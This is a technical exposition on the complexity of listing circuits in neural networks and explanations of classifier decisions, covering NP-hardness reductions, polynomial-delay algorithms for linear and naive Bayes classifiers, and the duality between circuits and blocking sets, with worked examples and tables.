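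These examples show that a particular algorithm can meet one standard but not a stricter one. It is harder to find a problem where some algorithm meets the weaker standard but none meets the stricter one. *On The Complexity of Enumeration* (2017) proves, assuming the exponential-time hypothesis, that some problems can be solved in incremental polynomial time but not with polynomial delay. According to Strozecki, no such assumption is needed if the answers can be hard to check.

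### Lists that are out of reach

Suppose an algorithm could always list all sufficient circuits with at most u neurons within p(n, C) steps, for some polynomial p. If there were no such circuit, it would stop within p(n, 0) steps without printing anything. We could therefore run it for p(n, 0) steps and conclude that a circuit exists if it has printed something or is still running, and that none exists otherwise. This test takes polynomial time, but deciding whether such a circuit exists is NP-hard, so no output-polynomial algorithm can list these circuits unless P = NP.

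The same argument applies to any listing problem for which it is NP-hard to decide whether the list is empty. For example, the algorithm would have to distinguish between the two 10-neuron clique networks from earlier. With a budget of 8 neurons, the network built from a triangle with an extra edge has one circuit on its list, and the network built from a square has none.

The list of all smallest circuits is never empty, so it needs a different argument. A similar case is listing the largest independent sets of a graph (the largest sets of vertices with no edge between any two). Johnson and colleagues state that no output-polynomial algorithm does this unless P = NP.

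For circuits, one can prove this by adding a decoy to the clique network. The decoy is a group of extra neurons that can turn the output on by itself, but only if all are present. It has as many hidden neurons as the circuit for a clique of k vertices, so it is always a smallest circuit, and each such clique adds another. If the graph has no such clique, an output-polynomial algorithm prints the decoy and stops within p(n, 1) steps. If the algorithm prints a second circuit or is still running after that many steps, the graph has a clique of that size.

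An algorithm that lists sufficient circuits from smallest to largest with polynomial delay would print a smallest circuit in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP. The same is true of incremental polynomial time, which allows longer delays only as more circuits are printed, so the first circuit must still appear in polynomial time.

Johnson and colleagues point out that requiring a list to be in a particular order doesn't affect whether it can be produced in output-polynomial time, because an algorithm can generate the whole list, sort it and then print it. But someone who wants to see the smallest circuit early would still have to wait until the algorithm had found every circuit.

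Even reversing the order of the output can matter. Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that lists a graph's maximal independent sets, which are independent sets that cannot be enlarged, in dictionary order with a delay of about n³ steps. The first set is easy to find by going through the vertices in order and taking each one that has no edge to a vertex already taken. But deciding whether a given set is the last in dictionary order is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can list the sets in reverse order with polynomial delay unless P = NP.

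Creignou and colleagues study listing problems in which each step is itself hard. They let the algorithm consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question from a chosen class in one step. In practice, a SAT solver can serve as the oracle for NP, although it may take a very long time to answer some questions.

For known inputs, such an oracle is enough to list circuits in order of size with polynomial delay. A flashlight search fixes the size at 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, and at each size it goes through the components, choosing whether to keep each one. After each choice, it queries the oracle to check whether a sufficient circuit of that size fits the choices so far. It makes at most polynomially many queries per circuit.

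An NP oracle is probably too weak for efficiently listing circuits that must match the network on every input. Deciding whether such a circuit exists within a given budget is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so if an algorithm could list them with polynomial delay using only polynomial-sized queries to an NP oracle, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which most theorists consider unlikely.

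### Subset-minimal circuits

Neither obstacle applies when listing subset-minimal circuits of any size, in any order. The full network is always sufficient, so it contains at least one subset-minimal circuit, and the list is never empty. Because order doesn't matter, an algorithm can start with whichever circuit it finds first, even a very large one.

The listing may still be infeasible for other reasons, and the network built from the maximum cut problem in the previous section shows this for ordinary checks. That network is subset-minimal as a whole exactly when the graph has no cut of m edges. In that case it is also the only entry on the list, because any other sufficient circuit would be a proper part of it. An output-polynomial algorithm would then print only the full network and stop within p(n, 1) steps. If the graph did have such a cut, the algorithm would print a different circuit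 or still be running after p(n, 1) steps, so running it for that long would reveal whether the cut exists. No algorithm can therefore meet even the loosest of the three standards for ordinary checks unless P = NP.

With a monotone check, a greedy pass finds the first subset-minimal circuit in n checks, but the others may be much harder to find. In *Generating all maximal independent sets*, Lawler, Lenstra and Rinnooy Kan consider collections of sets that contain every subset of each member. They prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can list all the maximal members of every such collection in output-polynomial time if it can learn about a collection only by testing whether particular sets belong to it.

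The theorem covers circuits under a monotone check, meaning that if the network still passes after a set of components is removed, it also passes when only some of them are removed. The removable sets therefore form a collection of the kind in the theorem, and those that cannot be extended are exactly the sets that subset-minimal circuits leave out. Monotonicity alone is thus not enough to make listing these circuits feasible, and an algorithm must also use some other property of the network or its circuits.

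### The list for the 10-neuron network

The clique networks are helpful because their circuits follow a simple pattern. In the network built from the triangle ABC with the extra edge CD, the output is 1 if at least three edge neurons are active, and each edge neuron needs both its endpoints. The network therefore has four subset-minimal circuits, one for each choice of three edge neurons, and each circuit consists of those neurons, their endpoints, and the input and output neurons.

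| Edge neurons | Vertex neurons | Size of circuit |
|---|---|---|
| AB, AC, BC | A, B, C | 8 |
| AB, AC, CD | A, B, C, D | 9 |
| AB, BC, CD | A, B, C, D | 9 |
| AC, BC, CD | A, B, C, D | 9 |

For general k, the subset-minimal circuits correspond to the ways of choosing k(k − 1)/2 edges. A program can list them all with polynomial delay by going through these combinations one by one and adding the endpoints of the chosen edges, without searching. Finding the smallest circuit in the same networks, however, is NP-hard.

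The two facts are compatible because the list can be very long. The complete graph on 10 vertices has 45 edges. For k = 5, a circuit needs 10 edge neurons, so there are C(45, 10) = 3,190,187,286 subset-minimal circuits. At a million circuits per second, the program would take about 53 minutes to list them all. Only 252 circuits have the minimum size of 17 neurons, one for each choice of five vertices. The others have up to 22 neurons.

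Finding a smallest circuit in a complete graph doesn't require the list, because any five vertices form a clique. But the length of the list depends only on k and the number of edges. Another graph with 45 edges might have only one clique of five vertices, and its list would be just as long, with a single smallest circuit among the 3.2 billion entries.

The network built earlier from a 10-vertex clique and 45 separate edges is a more extreme case. The list contains C(90, 45) circuits, about 10²⁶, and only one of them is the smallest, with 57 neurons. A program that listed a billion circuits per second would take more than three billion years to finish, yet it would still have polynomial delay.

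A short list would make the smallest circuit easy to find. If a network has only 500 subset-minimal circuits and an algorithm lists them with polynomial delay, a researcher can list them all and pick the smallest. Every smallest circuit is on the list, since a circuit with a smaller sufficient part could not be the smallest. So, unless P = NP, some clique networks must have lists longer than any polynomial in their size. This argument does not show how long the lists are in trained networks.

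### Four premises

The case for output-sensitive methods needs four premises:

1. People want the list of circuits, or something they can learn only from it.
2. An algorithm can find the next circuit quickly.
3. The list is short in trained networks.
4. Each faithfulness check is cheap.

The total time is roughly the number of circuits times the number of checks per circuit times the time per check. If there are 500 circuits and each needs 1,000 checks, listing them all takes about 83 minutes at a hundredth of a second per check, but nearly a year at a minute per check. Three billion circuits would take about 950 years even at the faster speed. The method is therefore impractical if even one of these three numbers is too large.

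### Do people want the list?

In some other fields, users do want a list of solutions. Creignou and colleagues give the example of diagnosis, where users want the possible explanations and not just to learn whether one exists. Strozecki notes that when the best solution has no clear definition, researchers in biology and chemistry use listing algorithms to build libraries of candidates for experts to examine.

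Users also sometimes want to analyse several or even all of the explanations for a classifier's decision, as Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) observe in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*. For the simple models they study, both the smallest explanation and the whole list are easy to compute.

Circuit researchers have mostly looked for one small circuit. Hadad and colleagues say that researchers commonly treat smaller circuits as easier to interpret, and cite seven papers that do so. The uses that Adolfi and colleagues give for sufficient circuits also require only one circuit. A smallest circuit is the shortest description of how the network could produce a behaviour, and any sufficient circuit can be run on its own to make predictions. A list of circuits would add little for these uses, except as a way to find the smallest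 one.

Other uses depend on knowing the alternative circuits. Disabling a behaviour requires a necessary circuit, and finding one means considering every sufficient circuit. Adolfi and colleagues also connect robustness to redundancy, where one circuit can take over when another fails.

The 10-neuron network shows how a single circuit can mislead. Removing the edge neuron BC changes the output from 1 to 0 in the triangle's circuit, but has no effect on the output of the full network, because AB, AC and CD are still active. The list shows this, since one of its four circuits does not contain BC. All four contain the vertex neurons A, B and C, so removing any one of these turns the full network's output off.

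But one can find the shared neurons without the list. Under a monotone check, a component belongs to every sufficient circuit exactly when the full network fails without it. If some sufficient circuit lacked the component, the network without it would still contain that circuit and would pass. Testing each of the eight hidden neurons identifies A, B and C. This takes n checks for n components, however long the list is. The list is more useful for finding combinations, such as two edge neurons where removing either one is harmless but removing both breaks every circuit.

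A researcher may also want to know whether a circuit is the only explanation of a behaviour. Finding a second subset-minimal circuit would disprove this, but to prove it, an algorithm has to establish that no others exist. The time needed to detect the end of the list therefore matters. A program might find one circuit in seconds and then spend years ruling out a second.

A partial list can serve some of these purposes, but the order may make it unrepresentative. In the network with 3.2 billion circuits, each edge neuron belongs to 22% of them. But if the program goes through the combinations in dictionary order, the first 8,436 circuits all contain the same seven edge neurons, and someone who stopped after a thousand might conclude that those seven were essential.

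Random sampling avoids this bias. In the clique network, it only requires choosing 10 of the 45 edges at random and adding their endpoints. Strozecki points out that uniform sampling is closely connected to approximate counting, so it may be difficult in networks whose circuits have no such simple pattern.

Very long lists would be of little direct use even if a computer could produce them, because nobody can read three billion circuits. A random sample would estimate most summary statistics, such as how often each neuron appears, with a tiny fraction of the computation. The first premise is therefore most convincing when the list is short enough to examine and must be complete, for example to prove that a circuit is unique or to choose removals that leave no alternative intact.

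## Explanations by input features and the models that allow fast listing

Lawler and colleagues' theorem means that a fast listing algorithm needs more than a monotone check. Research on explaining a model's decisions by its input features, instead of its internal components, gives the clearest example of what else can help. For linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, an algorithm can list every subset-minimal explanation with polynomial delay.

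### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the decision. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose values could be changed to alter the decision while the rest stayed the same. Ordyniak and colleagues call sufficient reasons "abductive explanations".

Suppose a classifier has four features, each 0 or 1, with weights 5, 4, 3 and 2, and outputs 1 if the weighted sum is at least 8. In the input we want to explain, all four features are 1, so the sum is 14. If we name each feature by its weight, {5, 4} is a sufficient reason because these two features contribute 9 even if the others drop to 0. The set {5, 2} isn't one because it contributes only 7. The subset-minimal sufficient reasons are {5, 4}, {5, 3} and {4, 3, 2}. The subset-minimal contrastive reasons are {5, 4}, {5, 3}, {5, 2} and {4, 3}, since setting any of these pairs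 to 0 takes the sum below 8.

Fixing an extra feature never invalidates a sufficient reason, so the check is monotone and a single greedy pass finds a subset-minimal one. Most circuit checks lack this property, partly because they insert one replacement value for each missing component, whereas a sufficient reason has to hold for every value of the missing features. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) shows how much this choice matters. For a ReLU network, finding a smallest sufficient reason is

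- NP-complete if the other features take fixed baseline values
- Σ₂ᵖ-complete if they can take any value in a permitted range
- NP^PP-hard if they vary at random and the decision only has to survive with a chosen probability

The results for baseline values and permitted ranges match those for local and global circuits. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan and colleagues), Wäldchen and colleagues were the first to study the complexity of the probabilistic version. In 2021 they proved that it is NP^PP-hard for classifiers written as logical formulas. NP^PP is a larger class than NP, in which an NP search can also test whether most assignments satisfy a formula, which requires counting.

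People adopted the probabilistic version because the strict one can produce very large explanations, but the probabilistic check isn't monotone. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 0, and the input is (1, 1). If both features vary uniformly at random, the output is still 1 with probability 3/4. Fixing x₂ at 1 lowers that probability to 1/2. Finding even a subset-minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard for a single decision tree.

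### Hardness by type of model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared free binary decision diagrams, perceptrons and multilayer perceptrons, all with 0/1 features. A free binary decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches can merge and in which no path tests the same feature twice. A perceptron is a network with no hidden layer, so it is a linear classifier. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extended the comparison to global sufficient reasons, which are sets of features whose values determine the decision on every input. The table combines both papers' results.

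| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest contrastive reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the free features give a 1? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |
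| Is this feature in no subset-minimal sufficient reason? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest global sufficient reason | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

In a decision diagram, one can check a sufficient reason by following every path that agrees with the fixed values and seeing whether any of them ends in the other decision. Finding a smallest reason is still NP-complete, even for a decision tree. Checking a reason and finding a smallest one are both hard in a multilayer perceptron but easy in a perceptron, where taking the features with the largest weights until they reach the threshold always gives a smallest reason.

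No model is easiest for every question. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is easier for perceptrons than for decision diagrams, but counting is harder. Barceló and colleagues show that counting becomes easy for a perceptron with small integer weights.

Their hardness results for multilayer perceptrons need only a small, fixed number of layers. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, citing Adolfi and colleagues (2025) among others, that finding a smallest sufficient reason remains hard with a single hidden layer. A simple construction shows that even checking whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason is hard for such networks. Each term of a DNF formula gets a hidden neuron that is 1 when the term holds, and the output is 1 if any hidden neuron is on. The empty set is then a sufficient reason for the output 1 exactly when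 the formula is a tautology, which is coNP-complete to decide.

### Listing every reason for a linear classifier

The algorithm of Marques-Silva and colleagues sorts the features by how far each could lower the score if it took its worst value. In the example, these amounts are just the weights. The search then goes through the features from largest to smallest and decides whether to keep or skip each one. It follows two rules:

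- When the kept features reach the threshold, print them and go no further.
- Before making a choice, check that the kept features plus all the undecided ones would still reach the threshold. If not, don't make that choice.

| Choices so far | Kept | Still undecided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 5, keep 4 | 9 | 5 | Print {5, 4} |
| Keep 5, skip 4, keep 3 | 8 | 2 | Print {5, 3} |
| Keep 5, skip 4, skip 3 | 5 | 2 | At most 7, so never explored |
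| Skip 5, keep 4, keep 3, keep 2 | 9 | 0 | Print {4, 3, 2} |
| Skip 5, keep 4, skip 3 | 4 | 2 | At most 6, so never explored |
| Skip 5, skip 4 | 0 | 5 | At most 5, so never explored |

Every set the search prints is subset-minimal. The last feature added has the smallest weight in the set, and the sum fell short of the threshold without it. Removing any other feature would lower the sum at least as much.

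Every branch the search enters leads to at least one reason. If the kept and undecided features can reach the threshold together, keeping the undecided ones one at a time must eventually reach it, and the search prints a reason at that point. After printing a reason, the program therefore backs up at most n levels and goes down at most n levels before it prints the next one. The first reason is always a smallest one, and the program must also finish the sort before printing it, which takes about n log n steps.

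The sorting is essential because a search from the smallest weight to the largest could produce a set that is not minimal. For example, it could keep 2 and 3, skip 4 and keep 5. The total would be 10, but {2, 3, 5} is not minimal because {3, 5} is enough.

The order also lets the search avoid a question that is hard even for linear classifiers. Suppose we add a fifth feature with weight 1 and leave the threshold at 8. This feature belongs to a subset-minimal reason only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 7, because the set must reach 8 with the feature and fall short without it. Here 5 + 2 and 4 + 3 both work. With many large weights, deciding whether such a sum exists is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. The search never has to solve it, because it has already decided on all the other features when it reaches the smallest one. An algorithm that had to print the reasons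 containing the smallest feature first could not have polynomial delay unless P = NP.

Naive Bayes classifiers fit the same scheme because they multiply the probabilities of the observed feature values within each class, and taking logarithms turns these products into sums. In an example from the paper, a classifier predicts whether a listener is young or old from which of four radio stations they like. It predicts "young" for a listener who likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 or 4. Changing the answers for stations 1 to 4 could lower the score by 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49 respectively, and the fixed features must account for more than 12.26. Stations 1 and 2 together account for 12.33, and any set missing either of them falls short. The prediction therefore has one subset-minimal reason, that the listener likes station 1 and dislikes station 2.

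### Lists in practice

Marques-Silva and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 public datasets and explained 94,174 decisions, stopping at a million reasons for any one decision. The program took an average of 0.23 seconds per decision and never more than 12 seconds. It found an average of 29,207.5 reasons per decision. Some decisions had only one reason, while others reached the limit, so the true average could be higher.

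These results confirm that the delay is tiny, but also show that the lists can be far too long to read, even for models that many people regard as interpretable. In the worst case, the lists are much longer. If a classifier has 40 features of equal weight and needs any 20 of them, the input of all ones has about 138 billion subset-minimal reasons. At a million every 12 seconds, listing them would take 19 days.

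The researchers used the complete lists to count how often each feature appeared in the reasons for a decision. They then compared the most common features with the ones chosen by Anchor and SHAP, two popular heuristic explanation methods. On the two datasets they examined, the choices usually overlapped, but for more than 2,000 decisions Anchor's explanation contained none of the most common features. Those explanations may still be valid, since a feature that appears in few of the listed reasons can still belong to a valid one, but researchers can use the mismatch to decide which explanations to recheck.

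### Compiled models

Another approach is to translate the classifier into a form that makes the check easy. One such form is d-DNNF (deterministic decomposable negation normal form), a circuit of AND and OR gates in which the inputs of an AND gate share no features and at most one input of an OR gate can be true at a time. Because of these restrictions, multiplying at the AND gates and adding at the OR gates, with a correction for features that a branch does not mention, gives the number of assignments that make the circuit true. A set of features is a sufficient reason for the output 1 if, with those features fixed, this number equals the total number of ways to fill in the other features.

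A greedy pass finds one subset-minimal reason in polynomial time when the model is a d-DNNF circuit or a decision diagram. To find more, programs typically call a SAT solver repeatedly, each time to find a candidate set that the earlier answers do not rule out. Any of these calls may take exponential time, so this method does not guarantee a short delay between answers.

The translation can also fail. Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their program with STEP, which compiles a classifier into a related kind of diagram before listing the reasons. Because STEP accepts only binary features, they retrained the classifiers on binary versions of the data. With limits of two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory, STEP compiled 9 of the 37 classifiers, taking 1 to 4,300 seconds for each. It ran out of memory on 19 and out of time on the other 9. Excluding compilation time, STEP was still 4 to 20 times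 slower than their program at listing the reasons.

### When the list has only one entry

The number of local subset-minimal reasons can grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ, but Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one subset-minimal global sufficient reason.

Suppose two sets of features, S and T, each determine the decision on every input. Take any two inputs x and y that agree on the features S and T share. We can build a third input that copies x on S and y on T. It gets the same decision as x because it matches x on S, and the same decision as y because it matches y on T. So x and y get the same decision, which means the shared features are enough to determine it. There cannot be two different minimal sets, because the features they share would form a smaller set that also determines the decision.

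The unique set consists of the features that affect the decision on at least one input. In the four-feature classifier, all four do. For example, feature 2 matters when features 4 and 3 are on and feature 5 is off, because it raises the sum from 7 to 9. The global list therefore has one entry, {5, 4, 3, 2}, while the list for the input of all ones has three entries. A global reason often includes nearly every feature, so it may explain very little.

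Because of this uniqueness, one can find a multilayer perceptron's global reason with one verifier call per feature, whereas finding a smallest local reason can take exponentially many calls. For a perceptron, by contrast, the local problem is easy but the global one can be hard, since deciding whether a feature of weight 1 ever affects the output can again require solving subset sum.

Small changes to the question bring the long lists back:

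- **Probability:** if the features only have to determine the decision with a chosen average probability, *Unifying Formal Explanations* shows that there can again be exponentially many subset-minimal global reasons.
- **Restricted inputs:** the proof needs the mixed input to be possible, so it fails if some combinations of features never occur, the case Simas studied.
- **A different definition:** Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2026), in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, define a global sufficient reason as a condition that guarantees a particular decision. In the four-feature classifier, "5 and 4 are both 1" and "5 and 3 are both 1" each guarantee the output 1, and neither covers the other. Their conditions can also require two features to be equal, which makes checking one coNP-complete even for a decision diagram.

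Uniqueness does not carry over to circuits either. The XOR network from earlier has five subset-minimal circuits that match it on every input. The proof for features relies on mixing two inputs to make a third, and there is no similar way to mix two circuits.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* treats all of these problems as one task, finding a small set of features whose score reaches a target. For contrastive reasons, the score is the probability that varying the features changes the decision. Averaged over all inputs, this score is monotone, like the score for sufficient reasons. If the features are also independent, the contrastive score has diminishing returns, meaning that adding a given feature helps less when the set is already larger. A greedy algorithm that adds the most helpful feature at each step then finds a global contrastive reason that is larger than the minimum by a factor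 that grows only with the logarithm of the number of data points. For a single decision by a neural network or a tree ensemble, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP.

### Additive models

An additive model computes a separate function of each feature and adds the results. Each function can be a curve, a group of decision trees or a small neural network. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the method for linear classifiers still finds a smallest reason if one can compute the minimum and maximum of each function. The method sorts the features by how far each could move the score towards the other decision, then selects them from largest to smallest until the remaining features cannot change the decision.

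Computing those extremes can be hard. If each feature has only a few possible values, one can try them all, so the problem takes polynomial time whatever the functions are. The extremes are also easy to compute for smooth curves made of simple polynomials, even with continuous inputs. They are harder to compute for small neural networks with continuous inputs, where even checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete. Bassan and colleagues suggest grouping continuous values into a few bins, as developers of additive models often do.

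A verifier can also find the extremes of small networks. The algorithm in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* gives each feature an interval that contains its largest possible effect, then narrows the intervals in parallel until none overlap. Two features with exactly equal effects would never separate, so a program needs a rule for ties. Once the features are ordered, a binary search finds a smallest sufficient reason, and the number of further verifier calls is logarithmic in the number of features. A greedy pass on an ordinary network makes one call per feature and guarantees only a subset-minimal reason.

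The papers on additive models do not address listing, but the backtracking search would work unchanged if one knew the effects exactly and each feature could vary independently. Hidden layers therefore do not in themselves prevent fast listing, because layers that each handle only one feature slow the preparation without changing the search.

### Hidden neurons that combine features

Ordinary networks are different because their hidden neurons combine features. For example, suppose a network has two hidden neurons, one that is on when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and one that is on when x₃ and x₄ are both 1, and it outputs 1 if either neuron is on. If all four inputs are 1, the subset-minimal sufficient reasons are {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}. The four features play identical roles, so no ranking can separate them. In a linear classifier, swapping features of equal weight would keep the reason sufficient,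 but here swapping x₂ for x₃ turns {x₁, x₂} into {x₁, x₃}, which is not sufficient.

The check can also make listing infeasible. In the earlier network with one hidden neuron per term, the empty set is the only entry on the list if the formula is always true. As with the circuit lists in the previous section, running an output-polynomial algorithm for a limited time would determine whether the formula is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem.

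A fast check would not be enough to fix this. Another network with one hidden layer shows why. Start with a 3-SAT formula that has m conditions, and give the network two input features for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false". The hidden layer has

- two neurons for each condition, which together contribute 1 to the output's sum if at least one feature that satisfies the condition is on, and 0 otherwise (they compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(s − 1), where s is the number of such features that are on, and the output subtracts the second from the first)
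- one neuron for each variable, which contributes m if both of the variable's features are on

The output is 1 if the total is at least m. Turning a feature on never lowers the total, so one can check a proposed sufficient reason for the all-ones input by setting every feature outside it to 0 and running the network once.

The two features of any variable together form a sufficient reason. Any other subset-minimal reason cannot contain both features of a variable, so it must satisfy all m conditions without contradicting itself. The list therefore contains more than these pairs exactly when the formula has a solution. For example, the conditions "p or q", "p or not q" and "not p or q" give three subset-minimal reasons, the two pairs and {p true, q true}. Adding "not p or not q" leaves the formula with no solution, so the list contains only the pairs.

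An output-polynomial algorithm would again reveal whether the formula has a solution, so none exists unless P = NP. Checking for any answer besides the pairs requires solving the formula, whereas for a linear classifier a single addition shows whether a partial choice can lead to another answer.

The same argument works for circuits. Suppose we add a layer of neurons that copy the input features, treat those copies as the components, and use zero-ablation. The subset-minimal circuits for the input of all ones correspond exactly to the subset-minimal sufficient reasons. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can list the subset-minimal circuits of every network in output-polynomial time, even when the circuit check is monotone and takes only one run.

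## Listing circuits together with the sets that block them

The 3-SAT networks in the previous section show that a monotone one-run check is not enough for fast listing. The problem becomes easier if the algorithm also lists the ways to break the behaviour, and we measure its running time against the combined size of both lists. Hadad and colleagues call a set of components a blocking set if every sufficient circuit contains at least one component in the set. Adolfi and colleagues call this a necessary circuit, though they treat input and output neurons differently.

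When the check is monotone, removing a set from the full network and checking the remainder once is enough to tell whether the set is blocking. If the remainder fails, every subset of it fails too, so no circuit avoids the removed set.

The 10-neuron network built from the triangle ABC with the extra edge CD keeps its output on as long as at least three edge neurons are active. Removing the vertex neuron A turns off AB and AC, so {A} is a blocking set, and so are {B} and {C}. Any two of the four edge neurons also form a blocking set. So does D with AB, AC or BC, because removing D turns off CD. The network therefore has 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 minimal blocking sets (blocking sets that contain no smaller one), compared with four subset-minimal circuits.

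### Each list determines the other

A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. When the check is monotone, the minimal blocking sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the subset-minimal circuits, and vice versa.

The first half follows from the definition of a blocking set as one that shares a component with every sufficient circuit. Every sufficient circuit contains a subset-minimal one, so any set that shares a component with each subset-minimal sufficient circuit is a blocking set.

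For the second half, we show that a circuit is sufficient exactly when it hits every blocking set. A sufficient circuit hits every blocking set by definition. Now suppose that a circuit C fails, and let B be all the components outside C. Removing B leaves C, which fails, so B is a blocking set that C does not hit.

A smallest circuit is therefore a minimum hitting set of the blocking sets, one with the fewest elements. In the 10-neuron network, a hitting set must contain A, B and C, because each is a blocking set on its own. It needs at least three of the four edge neurons to hit every pair of them, and either D or all of AB, AC and BC to hit the pairs that include D. The smallest hitting set is A, B, C, AB, AC and BC, which is the triangle's circuit.

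The duality also holds for checks that aren't monotone if one applies the full definition of a blocking set, but the one-run test fails. In the XOR network from earlier, removing v₁ changes the output, yet {v₁} is not a blocking set because {v₂, v₄} is sufficient without it. The test also wrongly identifies {v₂}, {v₃}, {v₄} and {v₅} as blocking sets. An algorithm that relied on it would treat all five components as necessary in every circuit, although {v₁} is sufficient alone.

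Explanations in terms of input features have the same duality. Huang, Izza and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Explanations for d-DNNF Classifiers*, attribute the proof to Ignatiev and colleagues, who built on Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults. The four-feature classifier in the previous section had the minimal sufficient reasons {5, 4}, {5, 3} and {4, 3, 2}. Its minimal contrastive reasons are the minimal hitting sets of those reasons, which are {5, 4}, {5, 3}, {5, 2} and {4, 3}.

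### When one list is much longer than the other

Suppose a behaviour takes n successive steps, and either of two components can carry out each step. A minimal circuit keeps one component for each step, so there are 2ⁿ of them. A minimal blocking set removes both components for a single step, so there are only n.

Suppose there are n separate pathways of two components each, and any intact pathway produces the behaviour. Each pathway is a minimal circuit, so there are n minimal circuits. Blocking the behaviour requires breaking every pathway, so a minimal blocking set contains one component from each, and there are 2ⁿ such sets. The table shows how long it takes to print each list at one millisecond per item.

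| Arrangement | Minimal circuits | Time | Minimal blocking sets | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps in series | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes | 20 | 0.02 seconds |
| 20 parallel pathways | 20 | 0.02 seconds | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 50 steps in series | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 35,700 years | 50 | 0.05 seconds |
| 50 parallel pathways | 50 | 0.05 seconds | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 35,700 years |

The short list contains all the information in the long one. For the 50 steps in series, the 50 blocking sets show that a circuit works if it keeps at least one component from each pair, which is more useful to a reader than a list of a quadrillion circuits.

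Both lists can also be long. Elbassioni (2026), in *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing*, studies a formula that nests series and parallel arrangements in alternating layers. If we treat its variables as components, a version with 512 components has about 2.1 billion minimal circuits and 1.1 billion minimal blocking sets.

In the 3-SAT networks from the previous section, the two features of each variable act as a parallel pathway. If a formula with n variables has no solution, these n pairs are the only minimal circuits, and there are 2ⁿ minimal blocking sets, one for each assignment of true or false to the variables. Although there are only n circuits to list, an algorithm must show, directly or indirectly, that none of the 2ⁿ assignments satisfies the formula to confirm that the list is complete.

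### A solver loop that lists both

Liffiton and co-authors published a listing method called MARCO in 2016 to find minimal sets of contradictory conditions in a formula. Huang and colleagues adapted it to list sufficient and contrastive reasons together, and the same loop works for circuits under a monotone check:

1. Ask a SAT solver for a set of components, called a seed, that meets all the conditions collected so far. At the start there are none.
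2. If the seed passes the check, shrink it with a greedy pass to a subset-minimal circuit. Print the circuit and add the condition that future seeds must drop at least one of its components.
3. If the seed fails, the components outside it form a blocking set. Put them back one at a time, keeping each one in the network if the check still fails. The components that have to stay out form a minimal blocking set. Print it and add the condition that future seeds must keep at least one of its components.
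4. Repeat until no seed meets all the conditions.

The table traces the loop on two steps in series, where P or Q can do the first step and R or S the second. The greedy passes go through the components in alphabetical order. The solver may return any seed that meets the conditions, so other runs could find the sets in a different order.

| Round | Seed | Check | Printed | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
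| 1 | P, Q, R, S | passes | circuit {Q, S} | drop Q or S |
| 2 | P, R, S | passes | circuit {P, S} | drop P or S |
| 3 | P, Q, R | passes | circuit {Q, R} | drop Q or R |
| 4 | P, Q | fails | blocking set {R, S} | keep R or S |
| 5 | R, S | fails | blocking set {P, Q} | keep P or Q |
| 6 | P, R | passes | circuit {P, R} | drop P or R |
| 7 | none | – | – | – |

In the first round, the greedy pass deletes P, keeps Q because {R, S} would fail, deletes R and keeps S. In the fourth round, {P, Q} fails the check because neither P nor Q can carry out the second step. Putting back either R or S would make the check pass, so both stay in the blocking set.

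The loop never lists the same set twice. Each new seed contains no listed circuit, so any circuit found inside it is new. The seed also shares at least one component with every listed blocking set, so any blocking set found among the components outside it is new too. When the solver finds no more seeds, both lists are complete, because a missing minimal circuit would itself be a valid seed.

Each item requires one call to the solver and, for m components, at most m + 1 checks. The solver may handle these calls well at first. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, reports that modern SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of conditions. But every printed set adds a condition, so listing a billion sets adds a billion conditions to the formula. Even an instant solver would not guarantee polynomial delay for the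 circuits alone, because the loop could print exponentially many blocking sets between consecutive circuits.

### The fewest checks that can prove a list complete

Any method that examines the network only through the check must run the check at least as many times as there are minimal circuits and minimal blocking sets combined.

A program must check every minimal circuit to guarantee that its list is correct. Suppose it prints the complete list without checking one of them, C. A second check could reject C and otherwise give the same answers as the first. The second check would still be monotone, because every proper part of C already failed. The program would get the same answers from both checks and print the same list, which would be wrong for the second check because it includes C.

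Similarly, for each minimal blocking set B, the program has to check the network without B. If it skipped that check, it would get the same answers from a second test that accepts the network without B but otherwise matches the first. The second test would still be monotone, since every larger circuit already passes. Under it, the network without B would be a minimal circuit, since everything inside it still fails, and the program's list would miss it. The required checks are all on different sets, so the program must make at least as many checks as there are entries in the two lists combined.

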